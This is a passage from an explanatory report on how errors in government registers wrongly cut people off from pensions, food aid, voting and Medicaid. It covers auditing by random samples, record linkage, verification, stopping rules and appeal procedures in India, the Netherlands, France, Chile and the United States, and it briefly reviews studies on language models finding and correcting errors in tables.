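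Haryana's pension table has a similar category, "untraceable", for pensioners who have not drawn their money for three months and have not supplied bank details. The state stopped 6,635 pensions for this reason in 2019, and by 2023 the number had fallen to 28. An interviewee told 1619 Education that when a pensioner in Rajasthan tries to collect the money but fails the electronic identity check, the system keeps no record of the visit. In the data, that pensioner looks the same as somebody who has died or moved away. Rajasthan cancelled about 1.3 million pensions in 2023–24, citing death or migration, but many of those pensioners were alive and had not moved away. The system did not log their attempts to collect, so the number who tried is unknown.

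A suspicion can also become a record. The Dutch tax authority kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and being on it raised a person's risk score for childcare benefit, according to Against Child Trafficking's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*. People on the list had no way to find out why they were there. In the scandal that followed, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud and excluded them from benefits, according to Peeters and Widlak's *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (2023). Many had to repay money they had been entitled to, which left them with large debts.

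A risk model can reinforce such a suspicion even if officials judge every case correctly. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families have the same rate of irregular claims, 5%. Because of the blacklist, officials check 100 families in one group and 500 in the other, and find 5 and 25 irregular claims. A model trained with unchecked families labelled as honest will rate the second group five times as risky, and officials will then check that group even more often. Training the model only on checked cases would give 5% for both groups here, but in practice the way officials choose whom to check can bias the result. Random checks, such as those the DWP includes among its referrals, avoid this problem.

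### What a correction costs

People can request changes to Haryana's register online, but the one-time password for logging in goes to the phone of the head of the family. A woman who has separated from her husband may therefore need his help. Requests about electricity bills then go to the electricity company, those about caste to revenue officials, and those about deaths to the district administration, which checks in person.

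In the roughly two years to August 2023, the state received 5.3 million correction requests, about one for every five people on the register. More than a million were only to update a phone number. The state had resolved 88% of all requests by then, but its figures do not show how many people got the change they wanted or how long they waited.

When Ashok, a farm labourer in Madhya Pradesh, was due a payment of 6,000 rupees a year, he discovered that officials had recorded him as dead. He wrote to the head of the district administration and raised the matter at a public hearing. Village officials then visited him and said he would have to prove he was alive. "I stood in front of them," he told the People's Archive of Rural India (*Dead men tell tales in Shivpuri*). In Rajasthan, Sangri Devi, who is visually impaired, went without her pension of 750 rupees a month for more than two years,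 losing at least 18,000 rupees.

Journalists look for people with serious problems, so these cases do not show how hard it typically is to get a record corrected. Haryana could find out by sampling its 5.3 million requests at random and asking people how many trips they made, what wages they lost and how long they went without benefits.

The cost of correcting a record matters most when the benefit is small. If each trip to an office costs Ashok a day's pay of, say, 400 rupees, 15 trips would cost as much as a year of the payment he is trying to recover. If he thinks he has only an even chance of success, he might reasonably give up after seven. The false entry would then stay in the register, and the office that keeps it would receive no more complaints about it.

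## Checks that find wrong records before payments stop

People like Ashok discover a wrong entry when they lose money over it, and some give up before anyone corrects it. Agencies can also look for errors themselves, starting by testing the register before they match any records.

### Comparing a register with the world

Auditors can sample a register in two directions. The ACE Project, an online resource on running elections, calls them "list to voters" and "people to list". In the first, auditors pick entries at random and look for the people named. In the second, they pick people at random and look them up in the register.

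Auditors who sampled from the vehicle register would find that Selvam no longer has the van. They would miss the neighbour's car, which is registered to his brother in another state. To find it, they would have to pick households at random, see what they drive and then search the register. If a rule excludes vehicle owners, the first method finds people at risk of wrongful exclusion and the second finds wrongful inclusions. If a scheme pays only registered landowners, it is the other way round. The Dutch address survey used both methods.

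The number of entries to check depends on the precision the auditors want:

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *w*²

Here *p* is the share of wrong entries, *w* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Auditors don't know *p* in advance, so they usually assume 50%, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of five percentage points, the sample size *n* is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385. Auditors often round this up to 400.

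The size of the register hardly matters unless it is small. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, use a version of the formula that accounts for the number of records, *N*:

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)*N* / [*z*²*p*(1 − *p*) + *w*²(*N* − 1)]

A list of a million people needs a sample of only 385. The 2,724 voters Texas flagged as possible noncitizens would need a sample of 337. Denton County's 84 would need 70, so the county might as well check them all.

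A margin of error of five points is too wide to measure rare errors. If 0.22% of death entries are false, a sample of 400 entries has a 41% chance of containing none. Measuring that rate to within 0.1 points would take about 8,400 entries. Finding no errors in 400 entries shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.75%.

The formula also assumes that auditors get an answer for every entry they pick. Suppose they pick 400 vehicle entries, find 300 of the owners and learn that 30 no longer have the vehicle. The error rate is 10% among the owners they found, but between 7.5% and 32.5% among all 400. The 100 missing owners may have moved or died, which makes their entries more likely to be out of date.

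In Maharashtra, Narayanan and colleagues first chose villages at random and aimed for ten parcels in each, but some villages had too few recent sales, many parcels were too small and some owners refused to take part. They replaced villages and parcels until they had enough, so their results have no margin of error that applies to the whole state.

Comparing registers with one another is cheaper but is a weaker test. In August 2026 the Michigan Office of the Auditor General (2026) examined the state's voter rolls using lists of driving licences and deaths, which it had no reason to doubt but did not audit. It found that 99.99% of 8.3 million voters had complete and valid personal data on file, as Votebeat (2026) reported. An address can be complete and valid even after the voter has moved away, and the entry for Selvam's van would pass the same test. The MIT Election Lab (2023) described methods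 for auditing voter registration systems as still in their infancy.

### Using language models to find bad entries

Software can check every entry, whereas auditors can visit only a sample. A simple rule can find impossible values, such as a date of birth later than the date of death. Researchers have recently tested whether language models can write these rules or find the errors directly.

*Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) tested rules written by three language models on data the models had not seen. On average, the rules found 87% of the errors of each type, but only 58% for one type that takes several forms. The rules that never flagged a correct value still covered at least half of the faulty rows in four of five datasets. Officials can read such a rule before using it, and it will give the same result for identical records.

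In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models could find and correct errors in tables. One table listed American hospitals, and nearly all its errors were characters replaced by an "x". The researchers suspected that the models did well partly because their training data included information about the hospitals, so they made copies with invented names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, leaving the errors in the same places.

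The table shows the range of F1 scores for the four commercial models on these details. F1 combines the share of a model's edits that were right with the share of errors it dealt with, and a perfect score is 1.

| Hospital names | Finding errors | Correcting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.95–1.00 | 0.78–0.94 |
| Invented from English words | 0.71–0.97 | 0.50–0.71 |
| Invented from meaningless syllables | 0.65–0.73 | 0.16–0.62 |

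Residents of an Indian village are more like the invented hospitals than the real ones, because a model is unlikely to have learned their names and addresses. The fall in the last column is partly unavoidable, because nobody can work out the missing digit of a random phone number without another source.

Models can also damage correct entries. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave well-known films a different director and asked the models to treat the table as correct. The commercial models still changed up to 40% of the directors back to the real ones, and at least 68% without that instruction. A model cleaning a vehicle register might change "Selvan" to the more familiar "Selvam", falsely linking a van to a man who doesn't own one. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that systems in which AI agents clean data lack effective safeguards against accumulating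 errors and invented corrections. It is safer to have a model suggest entries for a person to check.

According to *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), the errors a model finds depend partly on how the table is presented, and models still have difficulty handling errors even after someone points them out.

These experiments used benchmark tables, not government registers, and many of the errors were visible in the tables themselves. The entry for Selvam's van has a valid number plate, a real name and a real address, so a model could not find the error from the register alone. Insurance records showing that nobody had insured the van in Selvam's name since 2023 might help.

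### Reviewing links by hand

Once a program has linked the records, staff can review a sample of the links. In the invented district described earlier, a threshold of 20 points linked 1,940 people to a vehicle, 90 of them wrongly. A random sample of 400 links would contain about 19 wrong ones, so staff could estimate that about 5% of the links are wrong, give or take two percentage points.

Reviewers would learn nothing from that sample about the 150 vehicle owners the program missed. To find missed links, they also need pairs that scored below the threshold, although those will not include pairs the program never compared. Reviewing links by hand also does not catch register errors, because a clerk would rightly approve the link between Selvam and his old van.

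Lam and colleagues at NHS England, University College London and other universities tested how to choose pairs of records for review. They took 50,000 historical records for which the correct answers were known, scored 478,307 pairs with the Splink software, and sorted the pairs into ten bands by score.

| Band | Model's average match probability | Pairs that really matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 27% |
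| 6 | 2% | 71% |
| 7 | 15% | 73% |
| 8 | 71% | 89% |
| 9 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.99% |

The model's match probabilities were reliable at the top of the range but far too low in the middle. More than 40% of the true matches were in the seven lowest bands, where the average probability was 15% or less. With other data, a model's probabilities can be too high, for instance where many families share a few names. An agency has to review pairs from its own registers to find out whether its model's probabilities are accurate.

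One method gives priority to records with several plausible matches, as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of serious candidates. Two equally likely candidates give a perplexity of 2, while candidates with probabilities of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. A small group of 293 records had an average perplexity of 77. In a benefit system, people with common names would tend to have high values, so clerks would spend more time on the cases where false links are most likely.

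The simulated reviewers classified 109,479 pairs, but the resulting estimate of the overall match rate was off by 4.2 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The error was almost identical in all five repetitions, so it seems to come from how the method chose or weighted pairs, not from chance. An agency that needs only its overall rate of false links may do better with a simple random sample. The simulation also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

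An overall rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose 40 of the 400 sampled links involve Muslim families in Hyderabad. The margin of error for those families could be as wide as 15 points, too wide to show whether common names such as Syed and Ali lead to more false links. The agency would need about 400 links from that group alone to reduce the margin to five points.

### Why Amnesty International could not test Telangana's system

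Outsiders who cannot see the links can sometimes test the software with made-up records. Amnesty International spent a year trying to do this with Samagra Vedika, which linked Bismillah Bee to another man's car. Its researchers planned to create fictitious people, decide which records belonged to the same person and submit several versions of the data. Comparing the software's matches with the right answers would show how often it made mistakes and whether it made more for some groups.

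The researchers knew how the state's data was structured because journalists and other researchers had obtained descriptions under India's right to information law. But the software belonged to Posidex. Indian law lets officials withhold trade secrets unless disclosure serves a larger public interest. According to Amnesty, officials replied that the company had rights over the code and data, and did not consider the public interest.

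Amnesty then turned to EntityMatch, the general product on which Posidex had based Samagra Vedika. Anyone could buy access, but the independent researchers involved could not afford it. Buyers might also have had to sign a confidentiality agreement, which could have prevented them from publishing results. Amnesty wrote to Posidex before publishing its account and received no reply.

A completed audit of the general product would have left some questions open, because Telangana may have used different settings, including a different threshold. It would also have measured only linkage errors, since a test with fictitious people cannot show how many real families have an outdated vehicle entry. The state already had the software and could have run the same test at little cost. Governments could also write contracts that require companies to give independent auditors free access, which is close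 to what Amnesty recommends.

### Trial runs

In a trial run, the agency matches real data and applies the rule but takes no action against the people flagged. It can then look for odd patterns in the results. In Haryana, a trial run would have shown that Yamunanagar had about 40 times the average number of flags in the other districts. Officials could then have looked for the cause while the pensioners were still being paid.

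Totals are less useful for catching errors that barely change them, such as HMRC's unplanned five-year search. Someone reading a few dozen individual flags would have seen holidays from 2023.

Running the match again a few weeks later helps too. If Selvam's correction reaches the vehicle register between the two runs, his flag will disappear the second time. Missouri's second search cleared most of the voters flagged in St. Louis County, but by then the state had told counties to block them from voting.

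A trial run cannot show whether a flag that persists is correct. HMRC's pilot did investigate its flags, but it stopped the payments first.

### Checking a second source

Independent verification means confirming a flag with a second source before acting on it. This can greatly reduce the number of wrong flags if the two sources make different mistakes. In the food programme from the previous examples, 1,000 of a million recipients are ineligible. Suppose a second source confirms 5% of the wrong flags and 90% of the right ones.

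| Second source | Wrong flags left | Right flags left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,990 | 900 | 92% |
| Fully independent | 500 | 810 | 38% |
| Repeats half of the wrong entries | 5,245 | 810 | 87% |

In the last row, the second source copies its data from the first for half of the wrongly flagged people, so it repeats those errors, as happened when Haryana rechecked its recorded deaths. Agencies therefore need to know where a source gets its data before they rely on its agreement with another source.

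A second source also misses people it has no information about. HMRC's payroll check, for example, misses parents without an employer. An agency that treats missing information as confirmation will wrongly exclude these people.

### Investigating a random sample of flags

Before stopping any payments, an agency can estimate how many of its flags are wrong by picking flagged people at random and investigating until it knows whether each one is eligible. A visit or interview can reveal a wrong flag whether it came from an outdated entry, a false link or a bad inference. The visits in India's Rightful Targeting exercise could have provided this estimate if the states had chosen some of the cases at random and published the results. If inspectors start with the cases that are easiest to settle, the share of flags they confirm may not apply to the rest.

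Investigators need evidence beyond the records used in the match. If Texas had investigated a random sample of 337 of its 2,724 flagged voters, it could have expected at least 70 of them to be citizens. But SAVE did not yet have the passport records that later cleared most of the wrongly flagged citizens, so officials would have had to contact the voters.

The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar did this kind of check in the Indian state of Jharkhand, but only after the state had acted. Between 2016 and 2018, officials cancelled about 144,000 ration cards in ten districts that the researchers had chosen at random. The state said it was removing fake cards. The researchers drew a random sample of the cancelled cards and sent people to find the households. About 10% of the households could not be found, which suggests that their cards were fake. The other 90%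 or so of the cards belonged to real households.

The result shows that most of the cancelled cards were not fake. The state could have learned this before cancelling any of them by tracing a random sample of only 400 cards, which would have put the share of real households at 90%, give or take three points. The result does not show that the state wrongly excluded 90% of the households, because some may have been too well off to qualify, have had a second card or have moved away. Tracing a household confirms that it exists, but checking whether it is eligible requires questions about its income and property.

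Checking a sample of flagged people does not find ineligible people the system missed. To find them, the agency must also investigate some unflagged people, like those in the DWP's random control group. If the sample shows that 80% of flags are right, about one in five of the remaining flagged people is still eligible, so each of them needs an individual check.

### Caps and stopping rules

A cap on new cases limits how many people errors can harm before somebody notices, though it does not find the errors. Suppose an agency suspends 2,000 people a week, 60% of them wrongly, and takes four weeks to get its first results. By then it will have suspended 4,800 eligible people. With a cap of 50 a week, like the one HMRC adopted for its second rollout, the number would be 120.

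The cap also delays recovering money from people who really are ineligible. At 50 cases a week, a list of 20,000 would take almost eight years. The agency therefore needs a rule for when its results are good enough to speed up or bad enough to stop.

One simple stopping rule is to investigate 50 random flags a week and stop if fewer than 30 are confirmed. If 75% of flags are right, the chance of stopping needlessly in a given week is 0.6%. The chance of stopping rises to 90% if only half are right. But even if 75% are right all year, the agency has a 28% chance of at least one needless stop, and officials might then start to ignore the rule.

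Election officials face a similar problem. In a risk-limiting audit, according to a Carter Center guide, auditors compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result and examine more ballots until the evidence for the result is strong enough. A benefits agency using the same approach would continue payments until the evidence shows that its flags are reliable.

A rule of this kind could start with a score of 1. The agency multiplies the score by 1.6 each time an investigator confirms a randomly chosen flag, and by 0.4 each time the flag turns out to be wrong. Each multiplier is the probability of that outcome if 80% of flags are right, divided by its probability if only 50% are right (0.8/0.5 and 0.2/0.5). The agency starts suspending people when the score reaches 20.

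If half or fewer of the flags are right, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if officials check it after every case. If 80% are right, it will reach 20 after fewer than 20 investigations on average. A score of 20 is evidence only that more than half of the flags are right. To be sure that at least 90% are right, an agency would need different multipliers and more investigations.

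The rule works only if the agency follows every sampled case to the end and counts the cases in the order it picked them. Otherwise, cases that are cleared quickly would make the flags look worse at first than they are, as in HMRC's early counts. The agency also has to start a new score whenever it changes the data or the rule, since the old results may no longer apply.

### Recording the cause of each error

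Investigators can also help prevent later errors by writing down why each wrong flag occurred. If many families had sold their vehicles, the transport office needs a better way to record sales. If the vehicles belonged to other people, the linkage software needs a higher threshold for matching records.

When Social Security Administration staff corrected a false death record, they were supposed to document the source of the false report, the reason for it, the evidence for removing it, and the date they met the person face to face. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reviewed a random sample of 175 of the 24,219 beneficiaries whose false death records the agency had corrected, and found that this information was often missing.

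| Result | Beneficiaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed the policy | 95 | 54% |
| Required record missing | 61 | 35% |
| Record incomplete | 17 | 10% |
| Payment record not updated to restore benefits | 2 | 1% |

In 78 cases, or 45%, staff had not documented why they recorded or removed the death. The margin of error is about seven points, so between 9,000 and 12,600 of the 24,219 corrections probably lack the same explanation. The auditors concluded that the agency could not identify trends or root causes, and so could not work out how to prevent the errors. It also lacked information that would help staff if somebody reported the same person dead again.

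The last row is the most serious for the people concerned. The register had been corrected to list them as alive, but staff had not taken the steps to restart their payments. Two cases in 175 would correspond to about 280 people, although with so few cases the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 1,000.

Part of the cause was that the agency's instructions were in two separate policies. One covered what to do when a person recorded as dead is alive, and the other told staff to document the correction. The first did not refer to the second, so employees who read only the first might not know they had to document the correction. The auditors suggested that the agency clarify its policies but made no formal recommendations.

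Auditors in Georgia examined about 7.9 million voter registrations and found about 2,570 potential noncitizens whom administrative failures had at some point placed on the rolls, according to WSB-TV. Of these registrations, 407 had a voting history. The auditors attributed most of the problems to human error, particularly at the Department of Driver Services. Removing the 2,570 names would correct the voter list, but the same mistakes would add more names unless the department changed how its staff handle registrations.

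## Notice, evidence and appeal for the people affected

When an agency's checks miss a wrong record, the person named in the record has to deal with the result. Kamala learned of her flag at the ration shop, after her grain had stopped, and needed papers that only a van dealer could supply. Before stopping her grain, the state could have written to her and sent an officer to look for the van. It could also have told the transport office what it learned, so that the next agency to use the record would not repeat the mistake.

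Procedures differ in whether payment stops before the agency hears the person, who must prove what, and whether a successful correction reaches the register.

| Procedure | When payment can stop | Who must prove what | Where a correction goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US matching act | After verification, notice and time to reply | The agency must confirm the match | The benefit decision |
| US Medicaid work checks | After notice and at least 30 days | The state searches its data, then the person fills the gaps | The state's case file |
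| French pre-filled forms | Claimants see the figures before each calculation | Claimants can replace a figure, usually without proof | The benefit calculation |
| Chile's household registry | Each benefit has its own rules | The household supplies documents | The shared registry |
| Dutch reporting centre | The centre does not control payments | Staff help the person trace the error | The register, if its keeper agrees |

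### The US matching act

In 1977 the US welfare department compared federal payrolls with lists of welfare recipients to find public employees drawing benefits improperly. Other agencies ran similar matches, and Congress became concerned that people were losing benefits over inaccurate data. It responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) sets out the law's rules for members of Congress.

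The act requires independent verification before an agency refuses, reduces, suspends or ends a federal benefit because of a match. The agency must also tell the person what it found and allow time to contest it. Verification covers the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had access to it, and when. These checks would catch several errors described earlier. Checking when Selvam had the van would reveal the sale, and checking whether he could use it would help if it belonged to his employer. Checking when Ruth earned her wages would have exposed Robodebt's averaging.

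Congress relaxed the verification requirement in 1990. Each agency that matches records has a Data Integrity Board, an internal committee that approves the matches. The board can now waive verification if the data covers only the person's identity and the benefits the other agency pays them, and if the board has a "high degree of confidence" that the data is accurate. The exception is sensible because an agency usually knows what it has paid, but the payment can still belong to somebody else with a similar name. In 1991 the White House budget office proposed guidance on how a board should judge whether it has that confidence, but it never published a final version.

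The stricter rule still applies to some matches. The federal health department lets state unemployment offices search a national directory of newly hired workers only if they treat a match as inconclusive and verify it before reducing anyone's benefit. A person can be listed after accepting a job that fell through.

The act originally gave everyone 30 days to respond. Since 1990, that period has applied only where a benefit programme's own rules don't set a different one. Agencies must also tell people that their records may be matched, but they can sometimes do so through an announcement in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which few claimants are likely to read.

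Many matches fall outside the act. It does not apply when a state compares its own vehicle register with its own benefit rolls, as Kamala's did, because the match uses no federal records. The act also exempts manual comparisons, several kinds of tax and law enforcement matches, and matches with data from private companies. It protects only citizens and permanent residents.

It is hard to tell how well agencies follow the act. Congress ended the consolidated reports on matching in the 1990s, and government auditors found in 2014 that agencies disagreed about which matches the act covers. Ortiz, describing the law as of December 2022, suggested that Congress might still want an accurate count of matching programmes. Without one, nobody can work out how many wrong flags verification catches.

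### Payment during an appeal

A person who receives notice may still fail to persuade the agency and want an independent review. That can take months, so it matters whether payments continue in the meantime.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could not end a family's welfare payments before giving them a hearing. The state already offered a hearing afterwards. The court reasoned that an eligible family without income might be unable to live while it waited, let alone prepare a case.

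Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to end disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, the value of further safeguards and the cost to the government. The court noted that disability benefits do not depend on poverty, and that medical reports usually settle such cases better than testimony. Yet people waited more than a year between losing the benefit and getting a final decision. Under the same test, a poor family disputing an unreliable match has a strong argument for a prior hearing.

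Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, must continue a person's coverage if they ask for a hearing before the date it would end, unless the dispute is purely about law or policy. If the person loses, the state may try to recover the cost of the care, so some people with good cases may let their coverage end for fear of debt. People also have little time to ask for a hearing, since states need to give only ten days' notice before ending coverage.

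Winning an appeal restores the benefit but, like a cleared flag, leaves the register entry as it was.

### French forms pre-filled from registers

French family benefits offices show people the data before using it. The reform covers the RSA, a minimum income, and the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for people in low-paid work. Claimants used to enter their income every three months, and 60% of the forms contained errors, according to the national audit body, the Cour des comptes. Many people left out sick pay or pensions. In 2024 the offices found about 1.8 million non-fraudulent overpayments of the top-up, averaging €334, or just under two months' benefit. Fear of such debts keeps some eligible people from claiming.

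After a pilot in five offices, the whole network switched to pre-filled forms in March 2025. Employers and public bodies report wages, unemployment benefit and sick pay every month, and the software copies the amounts onto the claimant's form. The claimant checks them, adds anything missing and confirms. Since July 2026 the offices have also pre-filled first applications, according to *RSA et prime d'activité* (2026), an announcement by Cnaf, the national family benefits fund.

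The offices now use older income data so that late reports have time to arrive. Benefits for April to June depend on earnings from December to February instead of January to March. The data are more reliable, but somebody who loses a job waits a month longer for the benefit to reflect it.

A claimant who changes a figure creates a correction request. In the pilot, staff rejected 87% of the requests they handled. Most often the claimant had replaced the "net social amount", which the law uses, with the pay that reached their bank account. After the national launch, requests arrived much faster than staff could examine them. The Cour des comptes gives the results for March to early June 2025:

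| How the offices handled the request | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Staff examined it | 22,423 | 167,151 |
| Closed without examination | 842,213 | 60,783 |

The offices automatically reject requests to change unemployment benefit, because over 99% of those in the pilot were wrong. They accept nearly all other requests unchecked. Rejecting these too would have been cheaper, but about 12% of the examined requests were justified, and people employed by private households made a disproportionate share of the justified ones. Cnaf judged that automatic rejection would put these people in difficulty.

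Accepting every change that claimants request, rather than rejecting them all, raises some benefits by €118 million a year and lowers others by €93 million, according to a July 2026 report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The net cost is only €25 million. The reductions are almost as large as the increases, which suggests confusion rather than widespread cheating.

About 14% of the requests, roughly 135,000 in three months, came from people who said they did not work for the employer on the form. Employers filed 8.4 million forms. Some of these requests may reveal linkage errors like the one that wrongly recorded Bismillah Bee's family as owning a car. Others may come from workers who know their employer by a different name. Staff examine some of these cases, but when a request is accepted unchecked, nobody learns whether the source was wrong, and a mistake the employer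 makes every month will appear on the next form too.

By January 2026 claimants were confirming 96% of forms unchanged, according to Cnaf's *Solidarité à la source, un an après* (2026). Cnaf's director takes this as a sign that the data are reliable and people understand them. The confirmation rate is weak evidence for either claim, because people can confirm a form without knowing which figure to expect.

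Better evidence comes from 1,800 older case files that Cnaf re-examined to see which errors pre-filling would have prevented. It estimated that the error rate for the top-up, about 24% of spending, would have fallen by 15 to 16 percentage points. Overpayments account for 10 to 11 of those points and underpayments for 5, so pre-filling would also have helped claimants who were paid too little. For the RSA, the estimated reduction was only 2 to 3 points, partly because almost a third of recipients have no other income to report.

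The forms still omit self-employed earnings, maintenance payments, investment income and income from abroad. Cnaf estimates that the reform saved €1.1 billion in 2025, but part of that comes from using older income. The first two-year error rate to reflect a full year of pre-filling is due in February 2028.

### Asking for a correction in Chile and the Netherlands

French claimants see their data every three months. In Chile, people can look up their data before they need a particular benefit. The Registro Social de Hogares, a household registry that replaced a survey-based system in 2016, places families in bands according to their income and needs, and many programmes use these bands to decide whom to help. The registry combines what families declare about their household with state records of earnings, pensions, property and vehicles.

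Families can ask their municipality to update what they declared, and can also request changes to information that came from state records, but they must provide supporting documents. In such a system, Kamala could find the van before any programme acted on it, and one accepted correction would help with every benefit that uses the registry. In Haryana, by contrast, the food department, the family register and the transport office each handled part of the problem.

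The municipality does not keep the tax or vehicle records, so a family may also have to ask the agency that keeps them to correct an error. Otherwise, the old entry could affect other decisions. Families have little reason to report errors in their favour, so correction requests alone will not make a registry accurate.

In 2021 the Dutch government set up the Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties (reporting centre for errors in government records) for people and businesses that cannot resolve an error with the responsible office. The centre helps them correct records and deal with the consequences. It could have helped Steven Romet, who had more than 1,700 vehicles registered in his name.

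The Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties (reporting point for errors in government registers) received 504 reports in 2021 and 1,115 in 2023, mostly from members of the public, according to Panteia's *Evaluatie Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties*, a study for the interior ministry. The reports most often involved municipalities and the tax authority. The study drew on surveys of 1,000 businesses and more than 750 members of the public, and on interviews with 23 people, including users, register keepers and staff. Users were mostly positive about the staff's expertise and helpfulness.

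Few people know that the centre exists, which is partly why its staff could cope with the 2023 caseload. CBS estimated that roughly 465,000 people were wrongly recorded in the population register, more than 400 times the number of 2023 reports, though most of those people probably needed no help.

The centre's powers are also limited. When Panteia evaluated it, the staff could not look at the population register, though the government was preparing a law to allow this. They had no formal authority to make recommendations to register keepers. Register keepers generally cooperated, but if one refused, the centre could not make it change the entry.

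### Medicaid work requirements

The United States will soon test notice on a much larger scale. From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to show that they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. Earning $580 a month, the equivalent of 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, also counts. The requirement mainly affects the roughly 20 million people aged 19 to 64 whom 40 states and the District of Columbia chose to cover.

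Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018. People had to report their hours every month, at first only through a website, and anyone who missed three months lost coverage for the rest of the year. More than 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of 2018, and a federal judge blocked the rule in March 2019. The health economist Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states. They found that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt, that about a third had heard nothing about it, and that employment did not rise.

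The 95% figure covers everyone in the target group, including those who kept their coverage, and is based on self-reports. The share who were eligible may have been lower among people who lost coverage. Even so, ineligibility alone can hardly explain losses on that scale.

The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) published the national rule, *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals*, in June 2026. Under the rule, a state must search payroll data, its own case files, food aid records and medical claims, as well as education records where privacy law allows, before asking anyone for proof. If the wage data show too few hours, the state must also check whether the person is studying or belongs to an exempt group, such as parents of children aged 13 or under, disabled veterans and people who are "medically frail".

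The rule also allows a state to use claims from the past 12 months to identify frail people, but not to conclude from a lack of claims that somebody is well. The person may previously have been uninsured, or the hospital's bill may not have reached the state's database yet. HMRC similarly inferred too much from missing data when it treated having no record of a return flight as evidence that a family had emigrated.

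If the search fails, the state sends a "notice of noncompliance". The name is misleading, because the state could not find proof but has not decided that the person broke the rule. The person has 30 calendar days from receiving the notice to show that they meet the requirement or are exempt, and can reply online, by phone, by post or in person. The notice must also explain how to reapply.

People already covered stay covered until the state finds them ineligible. Somebody who receives a notice on 10 March 2027 and does not answer would lose coverage by 31 May at the latest. Before ending coverage, the state must check whether the person qualifies for Medicaid on other grounds and give at least ten days' warning, with the right to a hearing. New applicants get the same 30 days but have no coverage while they wait. Unlike in Arkansas, people who lose coverage can reapply at any time (CMS fact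 sheet, 2026).

At renewal, states can send the notice of noncompliance with the renewal form, or wait until the form comes back incomplete or not at all. Waiting gives people a second chance to answer. But if the form also asks for something else, such as proof of address, and the person does not return it, the state can end coverage without sending the notice of noncompliance. A person with two gaps in their records can therefore get fewer warnings than a person with one, though the state must still give ordinary notice and the right to a hearing.

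Through 2027, states may accept a person's statement even if documents exist. From 2028, they generally must ask for documents such as payslips or class schedules if the person can reasonably get them. A daughter who looks after her disabled parents has no payslip, so the state must accept other information. A frail person whose condition does not appear in the data can rely on a sworn statement only once during a continuous period of coverage. CMS expects the person to have seen a doctor by the next renewal, which would produce a claim, but that may not happen if the nearest specialist has a long waiting list.

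A worker who proves her hours with payslips keeps her coverage, but the payslips do not change the wage database. If her employer's reports are incomplete, she may have to prove her hours again at the next renewal, as soon as six months later.

CMS expects the work requirement to reduce the number of people on Medicaid by 2.3 million in the 2027 financial year, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects 5.3 million more uninsured people by 2034. Neither total separates people who will not meet the requirement from those who will meet it but fail to prove it.

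### Why silence is weak evidence

Under the Medicaid rule, as in HMRC's second rollout, which gives families a month to reply, people who do not answer eventually lose the benefit. The agency has to do something about silence, or anyone could keep a benefit by ignoring the post. But a missing reply does not show that a person is ineligible. Its value as evidence depends on how often each group fails to answer:

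odds of ineligibility after silence = odds before × (share of ineligible people who are silent / share of eligible people who are silent)

Suppose 80% of ineligible people and 20% of eligible people do not reply. Silence then multiplies the odds of ineligibility by four, which may still leave most of the silent people eligible. For 1,000 notices:

| Eligible among those notified | Eligible and silent | Ineligible and silent | Eligible share of the silent |
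|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 720 | 3% |
| 60% | 120 | 320 | 27% |
| 90% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

If an agency does a good data search first and sends notices only to people it can't confirm as eligible, a failure to reply is better evidence that someone is ineligible. An agency that sends notices to everybody will mostly remove eligible people.

The assumption that a fifth of eligible people will not answer may be optimistic. In a French trial, the family benefits offices contacted people whose records suggested that they could claim the *prime d'activité*. According to inspectors cited by the Cour des comptes, 64% of those contacted were eligible but only 11% started receiving it. Even if all those recipients were eligible, more than four in five eligible people did not take up the benefit. The economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied older people in Pennsylvania who probably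 qualified for food aid. Within nine months, 11% of those who received a letter had enrolled, compared with 6% of those who were not contacted and 18% of those who received a letter and an offer of help by phone.

People probably respond more often when they risk losing a benefit than when they could gain one, so response rates to offers of benefits should not be applied directly to termination notices. Renewals are a closer comparison. Tatiana Homonoff and Jason Somerville studied food aid recipients in San Francisco, whose renewal interviews fell on randomly assigned dates, regardless of need. Those with later dates had less time to reschedule or send documents before the deadline, and were more likely to lose their benefits.

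When American states resumed Medicaid eligibility checks in 2023, after a pause during the pandemic, they removed more than 25 million people. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 69% of the removals were for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form. Some of these people had found insurance through a job and had no reason to reply. Before the checks resumed, the federal health department predicted that 6.8 million people would lose coverage while still eligible, with children and Black and Latino people especially affected.

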